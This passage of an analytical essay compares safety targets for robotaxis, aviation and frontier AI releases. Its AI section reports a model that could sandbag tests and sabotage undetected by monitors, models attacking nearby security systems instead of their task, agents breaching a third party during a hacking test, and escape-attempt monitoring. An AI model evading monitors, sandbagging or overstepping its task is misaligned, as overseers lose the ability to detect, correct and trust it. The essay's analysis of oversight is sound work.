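3. The chance of an accident in the next stage is therefore 0.13 × 0.77, or about 10 percent.

Three cars can run for the second month. The record would then be four car-months, which supports 12 more, though Bishop and colleagues use only nine cars in the third month. After that, the fleet has 13 accident-free car-months and can do another 39, which would take nine cars a little over four months.

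A steadily growing fleet uses up its allowance sooner than a fleet of constant size, because it drives more each month. Its total driving grows with the square of the time elapsed. If the next stage can include three times as much driving as the record so far, total driving can quadruple, which happens when the elapsed time doubles. A year of steady growth without an accident therefore justifies one more year at the same rate of growth.

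The following table gives the confidence a developer must have before operation starts.

| Next stage, as a multiple of all driving so far | Prior confidence needed for a 90% chance of no accident | For a 95% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 3 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 10 | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 | 89% | 95% | 99% |

A small step needs little prior confidence. When the next step is a hundred times as long as the past record, a clean record adds almost nothing to that confidence, as Littlewood and Strigini had found for software. The first month has no record behind it, so its only guarantee is the original 80 percent confidence.

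Strong earlier evidence can also shorten RAND's test. According to work that Bishop and colleagues cite, a developer that is 90 percent confident before testing that its cars' death rate is one hundredth of human drivers' would need 69 million death-free miles instead of 275 million. The hard part is justifying that 90 percent confidence from simulations and engineering practice.

The method also assumes that the cars and the conditions stay the same, so a summer of safe driving is poor evidence about winter. Bishop and colleagues think miles driven before a software update can still count if the developer shows convincingly that the update did not make the car less safe. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) estimates how much old miles should count when the conditions change. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions replace only about 120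 in the new ones, even though the new conditions contain fewer difficult situations.

Finally, one accident removes all the accumulated confidence in the fleet's safety. That is reasonable for a new fleet, because an acceptably safe car should almost never crash in its first 100,000 kilometres. A large fleet will have accidents even if it is safe, and its operator then has to estimate the accident rate in the ordinary way.

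### What the crash records show

Waymo has reached that stage. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's figure. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It counts every crash in which one of its cars hit something or was hit, regardless of fault.

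| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals here are calculated from the number of Waymo crashes and treat the human rate as exactly known, so they account for chance but not for errors in the human rate. For example, people do not report every injury crash to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate on the assumption that 32 percent go unreported. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be 74 percent instead of 82 percent. Waymo's injury crash rate would still be lower than the human rate, but this assumption affects the estimate more than the statistical uncertainty does.

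Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has been in one crash in 100 miles. A robotaxi that is hit after 100 miles has the same record as each of them, but looks twice as dangerous when compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles for both robotaxis and human drivers, much as aviation counts one collision as two accidents.

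The largest improvements are at junctions, where human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes and Waymo had 15. Crashes that injured pedestrians fell from an expected 93 to seven, and single-vehicle crashes from 72 to two. Rear-end crashes fell by only about half, from 169 to 88, and now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In many of them, somebody else probably drove into the robotaxi, which better software can do less to prevent.

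Waymo's researchers published the method in a journal as *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), with data from 56.7 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) checked the pattern without using mileage, by comparing the mix of crash types. Junction and single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, as expected if those rates had fallen more than the rest.

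The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that the cars had 68 percent fewer crashes per mile of the kind people would normally report to the police. The rates were 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

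The results varied by city. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) gives crash reductions of 76 percent in Phoenix, 71 percent in Los Angeles and 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the robotaxis crashed 4 percent more often, but the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that San Francisco's figure may partly reflect inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable. IIHS's comparison and Waymo's both depend on federal monitoring, which IIHS wanted improved.

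### Deaths

Waymo's record does not yet show whether its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. At the national rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison.

RAND's 275 million miles also had to be free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. The robotaxi did not cause the crash, but a comparison that ignores fault has to include the death. The fleet would need about 435 million miles to show the same thing with one death, and about 580 million with two. An analyst could leave out crashes the robotaxi did not cause, but would then also have to leave out of the human figures the crashes that the human driver did not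 cause.

The reduction in serious injuries is good evidence that deaths will also be lower, since both usually result from violent crashes. It is weaker evidence about a fault that causes few crashes, but deadly ones.

Frequent software changes make the problem harder, as Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Suppose the present version has driven only a tenth of the total distance. Human drivers would have had about 100 injury crashes over that distance, which is plenty for a comparison, but only 0.3 deaths. A company that updates its software every few months might never drive any single version far enough to measure its death rate.

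### Taking the same cars onto freeways

Nearly all of this evidence concerns surface streets. Waymo began taking passengers on California freeways in November 2025, which loosened the restrictions again even though the cars already had no drivers. The human baseline in Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, and Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison.

In May 2026 Waymo stopped its freeway rides because of problems around construction zones. It made corrections and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways, calling the cars an "imminent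 hazard to public safety".

According to Waymo, the cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt. The DMV had acted on precursors to accidents, as an aviation authority does when an aircraft strays off its track. The 82 percent reduction did not address this concern because it was measured on other roads. Three cars also made the same error in the same place, which three human drivers probably would not have done. Sataua reports that the restriction will last until Waymo can show that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also paused freeway rides in its other cities and is testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

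The DMV has not announced how many construction zones the cars must pass safely, or how many errors it would accept. A rule like the one for North Atlantic tracks could set both numbers. If the DMV wanted 95 percent confidence that a car enters a closure by mistake less than once in 10,000 encounters, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without an error. It could collect many of them with a specialist in the car, who would prevent any mistake, and the mistake would still be recorded. The 10,000 figure is only an example, and someone would have to choose the real one before testing started.

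### Cruise

General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, had also published favourable averages, announcing in September 2023 that over its first million driverless miles its cars had been in 65 percent fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) later found that Cruise's driverless cars had crashed more often per mile than Waymo's, though Cruise's figures covered only about three-quarters of a million miles.

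On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked, struck her and stopped. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car then started to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged the woman, who was trapped underneath, about 20 feet.

A human driver might well have hit her too, but would probably not have driven on. Pulling over is normally the safe thing to do after a crash, and the fault appeared only when someone was under the car. An average over a million miles is a poor guide to such a rare situation, because it may not occur once in that distance, and if it does, it adds only one crash to the total. Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

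The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, finding the cars unsafe and accusing the company of misrepresenting safety information. At a meeting with officials the day after the crash, Cruise staff who knew about the dragging had relied on a video to show it and had not mentioned it. The company insisted that it had played the full video, and a law firm it hired later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it. Cruise also left the dragging out of a report to the federal road safety regulator, and in November 2024 it admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a month later.

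Radar on the Irish coast could detect a stray aircraft whether or not the airline reported it. California had no independent way to check what a Cruise car did after a crash. A regulator in that position has to treat an incomplete report as a safety problem in itself, because every published average depends on the same company's reports.

### Whether human drivers are the right standard

Critics argue that the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Streetsblog USA called the bar "way too low". In the figures that Kalra and Paddock quote, alcohol was involved in 41 percent of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers account for few of the miles driven, leaving those crashes out would cut the human death rate to about 0.64 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars would then have to drive 466 million miles without a death,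 instead of 275 million, to show that they are at least as safe.

Reimer accepts human drivers as a starting point but told Sataua that a company wanting to expand has "gotta be magnitudes safer". One reason is that people expect a machine to do better than they would. Taken literally, "magnitudes" would mean two orders of magnitude, or 99 percent fewer crashes, and Waymo's 82 percent is well short of that.

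Waymo replies that the average driver is the right comparison for finding out what its cars have changed, since those are the drivers they replace. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo cites, its cars had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90 percent fewer than a stricter comparison group, recent models with modern safety equipment. No comparable figure exists for sober, attentive drivers.

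Another criticism is that Waymo's injury rate counts miles driven without passengers, when nobody inside the car can be hurt. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. Waymo replies that its figures include injuries to people outside the car, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on anyone being inside, fell by the same 82 percent. This mostly answers the criticism, but empty miles also expose other people to risk without taking anyone anywhere. If half the miles are empty, the injury crash rate per mile of passenger travel is double the rate per mile driven, and the reduction compared with someone driving their own car falls from 82 to about 64 percent.

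The main argument against a much higher standard is that delay leads to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that cars in widespread use would cover more miles and improve faster. In RAND's modelling, releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for nearly perfect ones. This is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it applies only once someone has shown that the cars are at least slightly safer. Nobody had yet shown this for Waymo's cars on freeways.

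The British standard of a careful and competent driver is a reasonable compromise, and regulators could make it measurable by requiring a crash rate a fixed percentage below the local average. They would still need separate requirements for construction zones, people trapped under the car and other dangers that hardly affect the average. On surface streets, Waymo's published figures would meet a requirement of 60 percent fewer injury crashes in all five cities they cover. They would miss a 75 percent requirement in Los Angeles, where the reduction is 65 percent, and in Phoenix, where it is 71 percent. Regulators would have to use serious injuries as a substitute for deaths for several more years, or until the fleet is much larger.

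## How developers have loosened limits on general-purpose models

Robotaxi companies can compare their crash rates with those of human drivers, but developers of general-purpose models have no such record for catastrophes. They decide on releases under rules they write themselves, called frontier safety frameworks. AI companies promised to publish these frameworks at a summit in Seoul in 2024. When SaferAI did its assessment in 2025, twelve companies had published theirs and six had not.

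### What the frameworks require before a release

Under most frameworks, the company lists dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold. It can then release the model if it judges the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model with "High" capability could significantly increase an existing danger, and one with "Critical" capability could create an unprecedented danger. OpenAI may release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model needs such safeguards even during development. An internal group of company leaders makes a recommendation, and top management decides. The same process applies when OpenAI loosens some limits on existing models. For example, OpenAI has to assess a model again if it publishes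 the model's weights and the earlier safety reports no longer apply.

Anthropic recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that its models will not make catastrophes significantly more likely. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company says it expects to meet this standard for help with known biological and chemical weapons, but does not guarantee it. It promises to keep its safeguards against such weapons at least as robust as they are now.

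For safeguards in general, Anthropic promises either to follow the practices described in its public risk reports or to report noteworthy changes, usually in the next report. It should also try to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. The reports come out every three to six months, so outsiders may not learn that a safeguard has been weakened until months later.

Google DeepMind reviews a safety case before launching a model that has reached one of its critical capability levels. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the case has to show that the company has reduced the risks to "manageable levels". For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale use inside the company. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower capability levels in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

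SaferAI's assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), also covers Meta and xAI, the developer of the Grok models. Meta commits to stopping development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. Meta requires its safeguards to reduce risk to "moderate levels" but does not define the term. xAI says it may temporarily shut down a system whose risks are "material and unjustifiable".

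Before a company releases a model or loosens a restriction, it has to determine whether its safeguards are sufficient. Words such as "strong", "manageable" and "moderate" leave this to the company's judgement.

### How the frameworks score on risk tolerance

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from aviation and nuclear power. One criterion was whether the company states the most risk it will accept, as a combination of probability and severity, and no company did.

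| Company | Whole framework | Setting a risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | below 10% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | 22% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | below 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 13% |

Anthropic's scores are for its May 2025 policy, which it has since rewritten. The scores measure companies' written commitments, so a careful company with a short document would do badly. A company could also score well for having a threshold, even one that is much too high.

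Several companies define severity. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its threshold at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Meta describes outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from online fraud, without giving numbers.

These definitions supply only half of a risk target, because they describe the event but set no limit on how often it may occur. A company could adopt OpenAI's definition and tolerate such an event once a century or once in a million years without changing the text of its framework.

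No company scored above 10 percent for setting numerical standards that the safeguards on a released model must meet. An earlier draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability, and xAI left them out of the final framework it published in August. Whatever xAI's reasons, a threshold doesn't limit what a company can release if the company can remove it after seeing the result.

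### Why a pass mark is not a risk target

xAI does limit the share of restricted questions that its models may answer in tests. A limit of this kind is a pass mark, and it can be useful for comparing models, but it does not limit harm.

Suppose a developer's limit lets a model answer 5 percent of dangerous requests in a test. Each year 100 people try to get dangerous instructions from the model, each using ten different wordings. If each try has an independent 5 percent chance of working, about 40 people get at least one answer. If 200 people try, about 80 succeed, though the model's test score is the same. An answer that repeats a textbook also counts the same in the score as one that solves the hardest step in making a weapon.

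The North Atlantic planners also used pass marks, such as the limit on time spent 30 miles or more off track, but they worked backwards from a target to set them. An AI developer could do the same. If it decided that on average no more than one of those 100 people should get an answer each year, the model could answer only about 0.1 percent of hostile requests, a fiftieth of the original limit. By the 3/n rule, the developer could show this with 95 percent confidence if the model answered none of about 3,000 hostile test requests. The developer would still have to justify the figure of one person a year by estimating how often such an answer leads to an attack and how much damage the attack does.

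### The release of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is a good test of the present system because Astra was the first model the company placed at its Critical level. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards it needed. The critical essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified these safeguards when it published the framework.

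The decision took less than four weeks:

- **7 August.** OpenAI determined that Astra might have Critical hacking ability.
- **18 August.** It announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and that its largest planned training run was still on hold.
- **28 August.** It restarted the large run.
- **1 September.** It concluded that Astra was Critical, and that the safeguards were sufficient for release.
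- **3 September.** It released Astra.

The first announcement, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), also attributed the pause to an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents taking a hacking test had compromised a third party's systems. Astra was not one of those agents. The pause was partial, because OpenAI continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls. Whether a partial pause satisfied the rule to halt development depends on when a model counts as Critical, and OpenAI did not formally classify Astra until after the large run had restarted.

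OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking requests refused when testers tried to defeat the safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Trials in which the model attacked nearby security systems instead of doing its task | 56% | None |
| Flags for more serious misbehaviour in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

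These are substantial improvements, but they don't show that Astra poses less risk than Sol, because Astra is also much better at hacking. It got a perfect score on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, and on a newer version of the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws. Failures to refuse fell almost fivefold, from 41 to 8.5 percent. For the same number of attempts, that lowers the risk only if the average failure does less than about five times as much damage as before.

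Repeated attempts also reduce the improvement. Someone who made ten independent attempts would get at least one answer from Astra 59 percent of the time, compared with 99.5 percent for Sol. These figures cover only the models' own refusals. The whole system should do better, because OpenAI also uses separate filters, looks for abuse across conversations, and makes the model more cautious with accounts it considers risky.

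Calculating an upper limit on the attack rate from the second row requires the number of trials. With 100 trials, seeing no attacks would rule out only rates above about 3 percent. OpenAI ran both models without their usual hacking safeguards, so the 56 percent is not a rate for ordinary use.

OpenAI also published a result that counted against the release. Astra was better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed, which made it harder to monitor. When researchers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI considered this alongside evidence that Astra was less likely to break rules. But the company didn't say in its announcements how much harder to monitor a model would have to be before it would hold the model back.

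OpenAI's framework requires an efficacy threshold for each safeguard, so the company may have set pass marks internally, but *Path to Astra* gives only the results. If OpenAI had used a target level of safety, it would first have chosen a limit, such as a maximum yearly chance that Astra's users cause a cyberattack with more than $1 billion in damage. It would then have estimated the number of attackers and their chance of getting past all the safeguards, and set the pass marks before testing. The monitoring result would also have changed the estimate, because if monitors miss twice as many harmful actions, twice as many get through.

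### Access for security professionals

In the public release, ordinary users could have GPT-6 Astra review code for security flaws but not write programs that exploit them, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI first gave the advanced functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) also reported, and planned to extend them to defenders through an access programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists the launch of a dedicated model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November.

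Refusal rates don't help much in deciding how fast to expand such a programme, because its purpose is to let approved users do what the public model refuses. The danger comes from approving the wrong people and from stolen accounts. If 100 criminals applied each year and OpenAI approved 2 percent of them, two a year would get the unrestricted functions. OpenAI could measure this approval rate by hiring people to submit false applications. If it rejected 150 in a row, it could be 95 percent confident that it approves fewer than 2 percent of similar applicants. This rate is much easier to establish than the chance of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could set a limit on it before each expansion.

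OpenAI also expects to loosen limits further for ordinary users. It acknowledged that Astra's safeguards would at first interrupt more legitimate work than it ultimately wants, and it plans to keep adjusting them. Each adjustment may be small, so a limit on total risk would be more useful than a comparison with the previous setting.

### Restarting the paused training

OpenAI set more specific requirements for restarting its training than it published for releasing Astra. It isolated model-written programs so that breaking into one system would not be enough to reach the internet. It also extended automated monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored activity.

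Two of the requirements are time limits. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitoring system flags a concern. If the system has found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. An observer could check whether OpenAI meets these limits, as radar operators checked how far aircraft strayed. But OpenAI did not connect the limits to any limit on harm, and a model with Astra's abilities might do a lot of damage in an hour.

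Suppose OpenAI would accept one serious escape every ten years and expects its models to attempt 20 a year. To meet that target, its safeguards could let through at most one attempt in 200. OpenAI could test them with simulated escape attempts, and they would need to stop about 600 in a row for it to be 95 percent confident that they met this requirement. It is already building automated tests that attack its own boundaries. The result would apply to real attempts only if the simulated ones resembled them, and OpenAI would need to check its guess of 20 attempts a year regularly against the monitors' records.

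### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

A company can also loosen the rule that governs all its restrictions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

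Anthropic's reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If it paused while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. The company acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises about models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors that have or will soon have such models can make that argument, Anthropic will at least match their overall safety. The board and a separate trust must approve any risk report in which a comparison with competitors plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

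*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that this honesty is better than a commitment Anthropic would not keep, but warns that other companies may use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points are reasonable. Nobody can calculate how much additional risk the new policy allows, because the old one did not put a number on "acceptable levels".

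OpenAI's framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. The requirement to remain more protective partly guards against this, because if two developers both followed it, the less protective one could never use the other as a reason to weaken its safeguards further. It doesn't protect against a competitor that has no such rule and keeps lowering its standards.

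### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. A company can show that it complies by signing a code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements. For each systemic risk, the company has to set criteria for deciding whether it is acceptable, normally by defining measurable tiers based on what the model can do. The company may add risk estimates but doesn't have to.

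The company must also leave a safety margin, because a model may improve after testing, tests may miss an ability, and people may get around safeguards. For example, if the company believes the real danger begins at a test score of 80, it could start treating a model as dangerous at 60. Under the code, the company chooses the size of the margin and must justify its choice.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and covers models they use only internally. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. New York's RAISE Act also covers catastrophic risk. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws treat a risk as catastrophic if it could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

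Neither the American laws nor the EU code sets a probability. The laws define how severe an event must be to count as catastrophic, and the code requires companies to decide what risk is acceptable. The American threshold is much lower than OpenAI's, so an attack that killed 500 people would count as catastrophic in California but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. California also counts only the damage from a single incident. If a model helped criminals carry out 10,000 separate ransomware attacks that cost $800,000 each, the total would be $8 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold.

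Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks may discourage them from including numbers. A developer that promised to keep a risk below 1 in 10,000 a year would have trouble defending a release if its own estimate was 2 in 10,000, but it would be much harder to show that a developer had broken its promise if it had promised only a strong argument. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Legislators could remove the disadvantage of stating a number by requiring every large developer to state one.

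### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

Developers can test a model's capabilities before release, but the harm it causes depends on how people later use it. OpenAI tracks only dangers for which it can build tests that closely follow the potential for harm. It also focuses on harms that were not possible with the tools of 2021, so there is no accident record for calculating a rate.

Developers have also loosened limits because specific rules go out of date. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer between tested models and dangerous ones. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. It later concluded that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. Even capability thresholds are hard to define. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again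 in July, and said the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts. Stating the tolerance would let outsiders examine it and make it obvious when the company weakened its standards.

Anterola and colleagues add that outsiders can't easily compare capability thresholds. OpenAI's High threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much additional harm to expect, so the same model could reach one and not the other. Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. It put off defining one in its 2025 policy and dropped the category in the February 2026 version. All three companies can claim to follow their safety commitments while applying quite different standards to similar models.

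The developers are right that they can't yet estimate the chance of a catastrophe well enough to base a release decision on that estimate alone. Capability thresholds also have real effects without such an estimate. OpenAI made a costly pause in training partly because Astra was approaching the Critical level. Anthropic's argument about competitors is a weaker reason to have no limit at all, since it could justify almost any risk as long as another company's model was more dangerous.

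A developer can publish the pass mark for each safeguard before it runs the tests, despite uncertainty and competition. OpenAI's framework already requires the company to set these pass marks, so publishing them first would mainly mean setting them earlier and accepting that outsiders could see when a model had failed.

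## What happens when the measured risk misses the target

A developer that publishes its pass marks in advance still has to decide what to do when a model fails one. The North Atlantic planners have faced this problem twice. In the late 1970s, monitoring did not confirm that aircraft navigated well enough for closer tracks. Since 2022, the estimated vertical risk has exceeded its target every year. Both times, part of the response was to propose changing how analysts calculate the risk.

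### The weighting dispute, 1978 to 1981

The monitoring that began in 1978 showed that wrong waypoints and misunderstandings between crews and controllers caused more errors than analysts had expected. The planners began working on remedies and looked more closely at how dangerous each kind of error was.

Some members of the group thought the test gave equal weight to errors that carried different risks. An aircraft with a wrong waypoint in its computer drifts towards that point and then returns to its route, so it endangers aircraft on the next track only near the waypoint. These members proposed averaging its risk over the whole distance between waypoints. Analysts would then weight each error by its cause before comparing the total with the limit on errors of 50 to 70 miles.

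The weights could determine whether the traffic passes. Suppose an aircraft flies straight towards a wrong waypoint 60 miles to the side, and ordinary errors are typically 3 miles. Averaged over that part of the route, the chance of being in line with traffic on the next track is a tenth of the chance at the waypoint itself. Now suppose analysts find 28 large errors in 120,900 flights. The fixed-sample test allows 22, so the traffic fails if each error counts as one. But if 12 of the 28 are waypoint errors and each of those counts as a tenth, the total is 17.2 and the traffic passes.

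The new analysis usually gave lower risk estimates for aircraft flying the same routes. The FAA therefore argued that the target should be recalibrated when the model changes. The planners had accepted 0.2 accidents per 10 million hours because of the old, deliberately cautious model's estimates for the 1968 tracks. If the new model gives half the old figure for the same traffic, the equivalent target is 0.1.

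The FAA had two further objections. First, averaging would let the risk near one waypoint exceed the target as long as it was low elsewhere. The old method applied the errors seen at the end of the crossing to the whole route, so the target limited the risk at every point. The FAA thought the planners were free to choose averaging, but that doing so would change what they meant by safety. Second, there were no mid-ocean data on how often crews made these mistakes or what path the aircraft then followed.

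The FAA wrote its paper to oppose the weighting and gives the supporters' reasons only briefly, but the supporters had a good case. A wrong waypoint puts an aircraft 60 miles off track for only part of the crossing, so a test that assumes the error lasts the whole way will overstate the average risk. The recalibration argument is also incomplete, because how far the target should move depends on what the new model would have given for the traffic of 1968, when planners first used the target. Most aircraft then navigated by radio aids such as Loran and may have made few waypoint errors. If so, both models would have given nearly the same figure for 1968, and the target would hardly have needed to change. The planners could have tested this by running both models on the old radar data.

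The spacing was cut to 60 miles on 30 October 1980, before the argument was settled. The group had considered the new analysis during its deliberations, but the FAA's account does not show how much the analysis influenced the decision. For an airspace that missed the target, the FAA suggested operational changes: stricter navigation limits, surveillance over parts of the tracks, or fewer aircraft.

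### The North Atlantic estimates since 2021

The same planning group now oversees vertical spacing of 1,000 feet. ICAO's annual safety reports for 2024 and 2025 give these collision risk estimates, in fatal accidents per billion flight hours. The target is 5 in each dimension.

| Year | Flight hours | Vertical risk | Lateral risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1.15 million | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 2022 | 1.90 million | 8.8 | 12.9 |
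| 2023 | 2.11 million | 20.3 | 12.7 |
| 2024 | 2.25 million | 33.1 | 8.1 |
| 2025 | 2.39 million | 22.0 | 4.9 |

Lateral risk met the target in 2025 for the first time since 2021, but vertical risk was still more than four times the target. Nearly all of the vertical risk is operational. In 2024, time spent at the wrong flight level accounted for 90 percent of the vertical estimate, and the most common cause of risky events in 2025 was poor coordination between neighbouring control centres.

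A few long events have a large effect on the vertical risk estimate. In 2025 aircraft spent about 195 minutes in total at levels where controllers were not protecting them, and two events contributed 44 percent of the estimate. Without those two, the estimate would still have been 12.4. The 2024 estimate would have been 17.3 without its four longest events. The 2024 estimate also appears to leave out one of those four, a deviation in Norwegian-controlled airspace for which the analysts had no traffic data. When they included it, using traffic figures from the neighbouring Icelandic airspace, the estimate rose to 39.0.

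No accident occurred in either year, and the spacing stayed at 1,000 feet.

### The claim that the region remains safe

In its 2025 report, ICAO maintains that safety in the region "meets or exceeds global expectations" even when the region misses the target in an individual year. According to ICAO's *Summary of Discussions and Conclusions of the Sixty First Meeting* (2025), the planning group had already agreed in June 2025 to add text to the 2024 safety report explaining that performance "remained strong", so that readers would not misunderstand the risk figures. ICAO's *Safety Performance Measures & Targets* (2026), a briefing from the chair of the region's safety oversight group, called operations "sound today".

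The vertical estimate has exceeded the target for four years in a row. The lack of accidents is weak evidence that the risk is lower than estimated. If the vertical estimates for 2022 to 2025 were right, the expected number of collisions over those years would be about 0.09, and there would be a 91 percent chance of none.

In a close call in November 2024, an aircraft climbed by mistake without clearance and levelled off beside another at the same height, on the same track and in the same direction. The second crew happened to be flying 2 miles right of the centreline, under the offset procedure that lets crews choose their position at random. In 2025 one operator still flew the centreline 70 percent of the time, though the ideal share is a third.

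The region's better argument is that its model is out of date because it doesn't account for anyone intervening when an aircraft strays. By 2024, about 70 percent of North Atlantic traffic could use satellite surveillance, which picks up the positions that aircraft broadcast. The true risk is therefore probably lower than the estimate.

It is hard to say how much lower the risk is. When controllers quickly spot an aircraft at the wrong level, they shorten the deviation that analysts feed into the model, and ICAO credits surveillance with doing this. Analysts who also add an alert controller to the model could therefore count the same benefit twice. Controllers also can't correct a deviation that nobody has noticed, and ICAO's briefing lists two undetected deviations that lasted 170 and 77 minutes.

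### The collision over Brazil

An accident in Brazil shows how operational error can defeat both surveillance and collision-avoidance equipment at once. On 29 September 2006, a Gol Boeing 737 and an Embraer Legacy business jet, flying in opposite directions on the same airway, collided at flight level 370 above the Amazon forest. All 154 people on the Boeing died. The business jet landed at an air base with its seven occupants unhurt.

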